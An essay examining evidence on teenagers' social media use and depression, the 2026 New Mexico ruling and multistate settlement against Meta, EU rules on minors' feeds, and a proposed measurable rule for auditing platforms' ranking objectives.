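Studies that follow teenagers over time can at least show whether social media use came before depressive symptoms. A Melbourne study, *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, surveyed 1,195 young people every year. Those who used social media for more than two hours a day were more likely to report high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than one hour. The difference was 6.3 people per 100, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 9.9. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.

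Researchers in Manchester reached the opposite result. They asked pupils each autumn about their social media use and emotional difficulties, and found that increases in use between the ages of about 12 and 15 did not harm mental health the following year, as Platformer reported.

The methods may explain much of the difference. A boy who is lonely throughout his early teens might spend four hours a day online and score high for worry every year. In a comparison between pupils, like the Melbourne study's, he adds to the link between time online and worry unless the researchers have measured and adjusted for his loneliness. In a comparison of each pupil's own changes from year to year, like the Manchester study's, he adds nothing to the link because neither his hours nor his worry score changes. This second method removes a good deal of confounding, but it can also miss real harm if social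 media made him miserable in the first place and has kept him that way. Neither study would detect a bad week that was over by the next survey.

The two sides also describe the size of the link so differently that it sounds like two findings. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, argues that time on social media predicts "basically zero" of young people's mental health once researchers control for personality, family and school. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* surveyed 365 adolescents with an average age of about 13 and found that measures such as having ever used social media accounted for 1% to 5% of the variation in symptoms.

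Heavy use can explain a small share of the variation in depressive symptoms and still be associated with many extra cases. In a hypothetical group of 500 teenagers who are light users and 500 who are heavy users, 20% of the light users and 26% of the heavy users have high depressive symptoms. Heavy use is then associated with 30 extra cases, but explains only about half of 1% of the variation. These two figures are consistent, and neither shows that heavy use causes the symptoms.

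Averages can also hide differences by age. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who have long questioned claims of large average harms, published research with colleagues in 2022 suggesting that adolescents are more sensitive to social media at some ages than at others. DSIT, which cites that work, concludes that nobody has definitively established a causal link but that several lines of evidence point to small, consistent negative effects. That seems about right, and it is compatible with much larger effects on a minority, such as the 223 teenagers in Meta's study.

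### Trials that cut use

Random assignment puts about as many lonely people in each group, so loneliness is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants, in which some people cut down on social media or stopped using it. Symptoms of depression fell by 0.25 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the group that cut down would have milder symptoms than a random person from the other group about 57% of the time.

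Most experiments on limiting social media use have studied adults, and the newer ones are less encouraging. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, describes four experiments in which capping young adults' use at 30 or 60 minutes a day brought no benefit, though most participants exceeded their caps. When few people comply, a trial measures the effect of being told to use less, and there may be no such effect even if using less would help.

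In the British government's pilot in May 2026, 309 young people aged 13 to 17 either limited each social media app to 15 minutes a day, lost access from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., deleted the apps, or changed nothing. Those with restrictions reported better sleep, mood and concentration. The curfew was the easiest to enforce and improved sleep most consistently, while deleting the apps reduced both distraction and contact with friends the most.

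Families were allocated partly by preference, and some switched groups, so these reports can't establish that the restrictions caused the improvements. The computer scientist Alan Woodward, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*, pointed out that families who volunteer are the most motivated to cut back and that people asked whether a measure helped tend to say yes. The pilot did have a control group, contrary to what Woodward said, but families weren't randomly assigned to it, so his objection is still largely valid.

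The pilot also makes it hard to separate the effects of ranking from those of messaging, because deleting Snapchat removes both the recommended videos and the group chat. The calm some teenagers reported and the isolation others reported could come from different parts of the app. YouTube, which American teenagers use more than any other platform, was exempt.

Better trials are coming. Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial* describes a plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, with the full trial due to start in autumn 2026. Orben leads the trial and anxiety is its main outcome, according to its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *The In Real Life (IRL) Trial*. For six weeks, an app will enforce a daily limit on social media, for example an hour, and a night-time curfew. The researchers will randomise whole school year groups so that no pupil has to cut down alone, as Yorkshire & Humber ARC's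 *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford* explains. PeerScreen, described in *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, applies the same idea to groups of two to six friends aged 13 to 24. Neither trial has reported results.

### Testing the objective itself

None of these trials changed what a ranking system aims at.

| Study | Ages | What the researchers vary |
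|---|---|---|
| Hiniker and colleagues | 3–5 | Autoplay and a lock-out |
| Born in Bradford | 12–15 | Daily time and night-time access |
| PeerScreen | 13–24 | Screen time |
| Ofcom's *Testing user controls with children* (2025) | 13–17 | How a sign-up page presents safety controls |
| Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) | 13–17, and adults | Default profile settings |

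The last two studies come from Britain's communications regulator. In the earlier one, 2,403 children went through the sign-up process of a mock video platform and then saw a feed of harmless videos. The study was testing something else, so it did not compare two ways of ranking the feed, though it could have. The later one found that most users in every age group kept the protective settings they were given.

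Companies have almost certainly compared ranking formulas on minors, since any launch test on a random sample of Instagram's users includes teenagers. But launch tests are too short, and measure too little beyond clicks and views, to show parents how a formula affects their children.

A trial that could settle the matter would vary the objective and the time separately. Pupils in some year groups would keep a feed ranked by predicted engagement. In others, the same app would rank the same stock of videos by predicted answers to a question asked the next morning, such as whether yesterday's viewing was worth it. Half of each would also have a limit of an hour a day:

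| | No limit | One hour a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by predicted engagement | A | B |
| Ranked by next-morning answers | C | D |

Comparing A with C shows what a new objective would do in practice, and comparing A with B shows the effect of time. People who would otherwise exceed the hour spend about the same time in B as in D, so any difference between B and D comes from what they watched.

The trial should last a school year, because three weeks is too short for habits to form or tastes to change. Every month the researchers would ask pupils whether they were glad of the time they had spent, and would not use the answers in the ranking. They would measure sleep and anxiety, and have people code a sample of what each pupil saw, as Meta's researchers did. They would also record use of other apps, in case pupils in the limited groups moved elsewhere, and report separately on isolated teenagers,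 who might be worse off under a change that helps their classmates. For 8-year-olds, the researchers would need simpler questions and reports from parents.

It would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$$

people. For the 0.25 that May and colleagues found, that is 256. For 0.05, already more than ranking changes usually achieve according to Cunningham and colleagues, it is 6,400. Randomising whole year groups raises the number again, because classmates resemble one another. With 100 pupils in a year group and a correlation of 0.02 between their scores, it roughly triples, to about 19,000 in each group. No school-based project could easily manage that, but Meta tested its survey-based ranking on more than 10 million users. A trial could be much smaller if its main outcome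 were something closer to the feed, such as regretted time or unwanted dieting videos.

The result could count against either side. If pupils in D did no better than those in B, while both did better than those in A, then limits are what matter, and the defenders who want engagement kept within limits are right. If pupils in D did clearly better than those in B, the objective matters even under a strict one-hour limit. If pupils in C regretted far less of their viewing than pupils in A but were just as anxious, engagement would have been a bad guide to what was good for them and a poor explanation of their distress.

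## Whether a different objective can be required and checked

An experiment that varied the objective would need a company's cooperation. New Mexico instead asked a court to order a new objective. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, and the First Judicial District Court heard the case in two parts in 2026. In March a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times by failing to inform young users of risks. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. In May Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning that they unreasonably interfered with the rights of the public. On 6 August he ruled that they were, but he did not order Meta to change its ranking.

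### What New Mexico asked for

The state wanted Meta to optimise minors' feeds for "integrity" (less harmful content and conduct) instead of engagement. Arvind Narayanan testified that this was technically possible. Meta's algorithms use the data they collect to get better at whatever goal engineers set, so they could improve at integrity as they now do at showing engaging content.

Narayanan also said Meta could optimise for educational goals, or give safety and well-being more influence. It could ask users more often what they value, rely less on implicit signals, and measure value over the long run. The judge repeated these options in his findings and accepted that Meta had a choice. He also found that the features Meta had designed to optimise engagement "were and are harmful to teenagers".

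However, a list of possible objectives is hard to turn into an order. A feed ranked for education would look very different from one ranked by what teenagers say they value, and Meta could have claimed to comply with either. "Integrity" mostly describes what a feed should leave out, so Meta could still have ranked the harmless videos by predicted engagement.

### Why the judge refused

The state proposed no numerical target for ranking, and the judge called its requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He did set a measurable target in another part of his order. Meta had 30 days to report the rate at which it detects new child sexual abuse material, and it must improve that rate by at least 5% by the end of the order. If the rate is 60% now, it presumably has to reach 63%. The target is modest and Meta does the measuring, but both sides will know whether the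 company has met it.

He also thought that the requests would interfere too much with Meta's business. If Meta is compared to a polluting factory, imposing a new objective would be like putting the factory in receivership, where someone else runs it, to cut its smoke. This objection is strong against an order that prescribes a formula but weaker against a limit on the harm a formula causes. The owner of a coal-fired factory may have to change fuel to meet a limit on smoke, but can still choose which fuel to use.

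His legal objection was that new ranking rules would directly change how Meta displays content, and so would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230. This fits awkwardly with his holding, earlier in the judgment, that Section 230 didn't protect Meta from the lawsuit because the state was suing over the platforms' design and not over what users had posted. It seems odd to treat an objective as part of the design when deciding liability but as content when deciding the remedy. He could answer that holding a company responsible for a design's effects is less intrusive than dictating a new design. Judge Davila, who had refused to block California's feed law a day earlier, was much less inclined to see a feed that predicts behaviour as protected speech.

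The judge's last worry was about competitors. Autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations are common across the industry, but only Meta was in court. Restricting them on Instagram alone could damage the company, and he expected heavy restrictions on one company to push users to others. He concluded that legislatures or regulators should make such rules. That is a good reason for one state's court to hold back, but it supports a law covering every large platform. Torrez has since urged state lawmakers and Congress to act, according to KUNM's *New Mexico Attorney General says Meta ruling should prompt action by lawmakers* (2026).

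### What he ordered instead

The order lasts five years and covers Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico. Meta must stop most push notifications to minors at night and during school hours, and must hide like counts from minors unless a parent agrees to show them. The judge considered these features less closely tied to content than the feed, so he felt freer to restrict them.

He also capped minors' use at 90 hours a month across the two apps, or about three hours a day. At the 46 minutes a day that Meta projected for its average Instagram user, a teenager would use only 23 hours a month. The cap would matter much more to the heaviest users. Among New Mexico's teenagers, the top 1% by time on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. Because the limit is monthly, a teenager could still spend ten hours a day on the apps for nine days before reaching it.

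The judge relied mainly on informing users to address the harms of ranking. Meta must show new teenage users a daily screen for their first 30 days. Some of these screens will explain how a feed can draw someone into a "rabbit hole" of similar content and how to reset the feed. But the judge also found that it is very hard for many teenagers to stop scrolling, so an explanation seems unlikely to help them much.

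Meta also has to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for mental health treatment. With the jury's penalty, the total is $942 million, or about six days of Meta's profit at its 2025 rate. The company made a profit of about $60 billion that year, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

The Los Angeles jury that had heard Zuckerberg's testimony also found against Meta in March. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. Enough such verdicts could make it expensive to hook teenagers, but a verdict in one person's case doesn't establish what a company should optimise for instead.

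### The settlement with the other states

A company can agree to terms that a court might not be able to impose. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers thought Meta did so on 26 August, when it settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Unlike the New Mexico judge, the states therefore had an opportunity to change Meta's objective. They used that opportunity mostly to limit when and how long teenagers can use the apps.

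| | New Mexico order | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it |
| Night-time | No push notifications, with some exceptions | No notifications, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. except to messages, by default |
| Non-personalised feed | Not required | Available to teenagers, and a parent can require it |
| Autoplay | Unchanged | Teenagers or parents can turn it off |
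| Ranking objective | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Oversight | Reports to the court twice a year | An independent auditor |

Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, but about $5 billion of that depends on its rivals accepting similar terms. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). These terms partly solve the competition problem that worried the New Mexico judge, because they give the states a reason to pursue TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat.

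The non-personalised feed shows posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order, and teenagers must be able to find the setting within three taps or swipes. Few teenagers are likely to use it, judging by how rarely people chose to hide like counts. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law objects that the deal relies too much on parents and doesn't confront "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms" (quoted in Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

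An exemption for videos of at least 22 minutes could still affect ranking. These videos don't count towards the daily limit, so a teenager who has used up her two hours can keep watching them, which gives Meta a new reason to recommend them. This side effect is useful if long videos are generally better for teenagers, but a company that wants more viewing time will also look for long videos that are hard to stop watching.

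The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, although the auditor's recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a platform-safety nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. The auditor's job is to check that Meta does what it agreed to do. Meta didn't agree to change its objective, so the auditor has no duty to judge it, despite being the person best placed to examine it.

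The digital rights group EFF (2026) calls the settlement a bad deal, especially for teenagers. It mainly objects to the surveillance the terms require. Meta will have to estimate the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in these states, look for adults who behave like teenagers, and track what teenagers see. Parents who supervise an account will receive the usernames of everyone who messages their child, which could be dangerous for a teenager whose parents are hostile. EFF would prefer that users of all ages get the same tools and decide for themselves how to use them.

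Optional tools would probably have few users, but the criticism also applies to any rule about minors' feeds, including one that sets a better objective. Such a rule requires age checks, and the platform has to study minors to find out whether the new ranking helps them. Platforms will also misjudge some ages. The settlement allows age checks to misclassify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and sets no limit on how many adults can be misclassified as teenagers.

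The states may get another opportunity to secure a good ranking rule. If Meta accepts stricter terms from any one of them, the others get the same terms within 30 days. An attorney general who negotiated such a rule would win it for all the states, so Meta will be reluctant to agree to it.

### The European approach

The European Union has gone further in specifying what a minor's feed should respond to. Article 28 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, advised companies to prioritise a minor's explicit signals over implicit ones based on engagement. Under this advice, a 14-year-old's request for fewer dieting videos should count for more than the time she spends looking at the next one.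 The guidelines also say that minors should be able to reset their feeds.

The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether companies comply with Article 28. They come closer to specifying a different objective than anything in the American order or settlement. But they don't set a number, so a company could claim to put explicit signals first without changing much.

The largest platforms also have to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had failed to do either. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The Commission also found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time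 tools. It thinks TikTok should phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings and said it would contest them. The Commission issued further preliminary findings against Meta in July and TikTok in November.

The duty to assess risk is easier to enforce than a duty to have a good objective. An official can read TikTok's assessment and see whether it considers night-time use by minors, but "adapting its recommender system" is about as vague as New Mexico's request. The Commission can start with a vague demand because a company under investigation can offer specific commitments, which the Commission can then make binding, but a judge who has to issue a final order needs the details at the start.

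### What an outsider would need to see

Moehring and colleagues propose several ways to make a platform's objective visible. They want companies to publish the weights in their ranking formulas and the measures used to judge the teams that build those formulas. They also want companies to run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months and have independent auditors check the results.

Published weights would show which signals a company counts, but they can be misleading about how much each one matters. Suppose a platform gives predicted survey answers a weight of 5 and predicted finishing a weight of 1. That looks like a feed ranked mostly by what teenagers say they value. But if the predicted chance of finishing typically differs by 20 percentage points from one video to the next, and the predicted survey answer by only 2, the typical effects on the score are:

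- Finishing: 1 × 0.20 = 0.20
- Survey answers: 5 × 0.02 = 0.10

Because finishing a video has twice the influence with a fifth of the weight, a regulator should ask for each signal's effect on the final order. The company could remove the engagement terms from the formula for a sample of real feeds and report how many of the top ten videos change. Even this test would miss engagement signals that affect the order through other terms. Meta's model for predicting survey answers on Facebook Reels relies partly on the predicted chance of a like, so removing the likes term wouldn't remove the influence of likes.

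The measures a company uses to judge its teams are harder to disguise, because they determine which changes reach users. An auditor could examine every launch test from the past year and identify those in which viewing time and teenagers' own ratings clearly moved in opposite directions. If there were 40 such tests, and the company chose the version with more viewing time in 36 of them, then engagement was its objective, whatever its formula included. Companies that defend engagement by arguing that users' choices reveal their preferences would have little basis for objecting when an auditor infers the companies' goals in the same way. But they could avoid this audit by never asking teenagers for ratings, so a rule would have to require ratings in every launch test that includes minors.

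Holdout experiments measure results instead of intentions. A company normally exempts a small random group of users from its recent changes and compares that group with everyone else a year later. This comparison can't show whether engagement is a good objective if both groups have feeds ranked by engagement. To test that, the holdout group would need a feed built for a different objective.

The holdout group also has to be large. In March 2024 Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico, so a 1% holdout would contain about 1,950 of them. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations in something the company records for everyone, such as late-night use. If only a tenth of users answered a survey, the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 0.2, several times the usual effect of ranking changes on well-being. A single state is therefore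 probably too small to run this test alone.

An independent auditor is needed to confirm that the published formula is the one the platform uses. The auditor could take a random sample of feeds recently shown to teenagers, rerun the ranking with the declared settings, and check that the same videos come out in the same order. The auditor under Meta's settlement may already have enough access to do this. In New Mexico, Meta has to keep its data library open to qualified researchers, and university review boards will decide who qualifies. That should make it harder for Meta to exclude its critics, but outside researchers can't rerun the ranking from the library alone.

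### A requirement precise enough to enforce

These tools could support a rule that doesn't tell a company what to recommend. It would let platforms keep engagement in minors' feeds only if those feeds did about as well by teenagers as feeds without it. The rule could apply to any platform with at least 5 million teenage users, which is part of the settlement's test for a significant new rival:

1. Every year the company gives a random group of users aged 13 to 17 a comparison feed for 12 months. It has the same videos and time limits as the ordinary feed, but the company may not rank it by predicted watching, liking, commenting, sharing or returning. The company chooses what to rank by instead.
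2. An outside body regularly asks a sample of teenagers with each feed whether they were glad of the time they spent on the app the day before. The company can't use their answers to train its systems.
3. At the end of the year, the company has to show that the share of teenagers who were not glad is at most 2 percentage points higher with the ordinary feed than with the comparison feed.
4. If it can't show this, the comparison feed becomes the default for minors until the ordinary feed passes a later test.
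5. An auditor reruns a sample of rankings from both feeds and publishes the results.

This rule would meet the New Mexico judge's demand for something objective and measurable. It would also leave the company in charge of its product and wouldn't favour any topic or opinion. But the fourth step could change what teenagers see, so Meta would still object that the rule violates the First Amendment and Section 230, and the judge might well agree. Because the rule should cover every large platform, it would have to come from a legislature or a settlement.

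Who has the burden of proof matters a great deal. Suppose the two feeds are equally good, and 30% of teenagers are not glad of their time with either. With 4,000 answers for each feed, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points. A company that had to show the gap was below 2 points would fail about half the time, even though its feed was no worse. With 16,000 answers for each feed, it would pass about 97% of the time. If the state had to prove the gap was above 2 points, small samples would help bad feeds pass. It is better to put the burden on the company, because it can collect more answers. If 5% of teenagers replied and each was asked once, 16,000 answers would require a group of 320,000 for each feed, which is feasible for a platform with 5 million teenage users.

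The company would still build the comparison feed itself, so it could assign its worst engineers to it. Teenagers would then regret their time on that feed, and the ordinary feed would pass easily. A regulator could limit this by requiring the same spending on both feeds, or by comparing the performance of different companies' comparison feeds. A feed can also avoid regret by being dull. A teenager who watches for two minutes and leaves has very little to regret, but the feed hasn't done her much good either. The outside body should therefore also ask teenagers how much of their time they were glad of, and require the ordinary feed to provide at least as many of those minutes as the comparison feed.

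Being glad of yesterday's viewing is also a narrow measure of welfare, since it leaves out harms such as lost sleep. Adding measures would help, but it would also cause more false alarms. If a harmless feed had to pass ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, it would fail at least one about 40% of the time. The regulator would have to choose a few outcomes in advance, and people would disagree about which ones.

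Averages could also hide serious harm to a minority. In Meta's study of body image, the teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies made up about a fifth of the sample. A feed could pass because it suited the other four-fifths. To check, the outside body would have to identify the teenagers who were unhappy with their bodies and link this to what they had watched, which is the kind of data that EFF doesn't want anyone to collect. Researchers could ask for volunteers and keep their answers from both the company and the states, but volunteers may not be typical.

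Younger children would gain the least. An 8-year-old who gave a false birth date would not be counted as an 8-year-old in the results. If the platform detected her, the settlement would require it to delete her account rather than improve her feed. A similar rule for apps made for younger children would have to rely on simpler questions, observation and parents' reports. Someone would first have to decide what a good feed for an 8-year-old should achieve.
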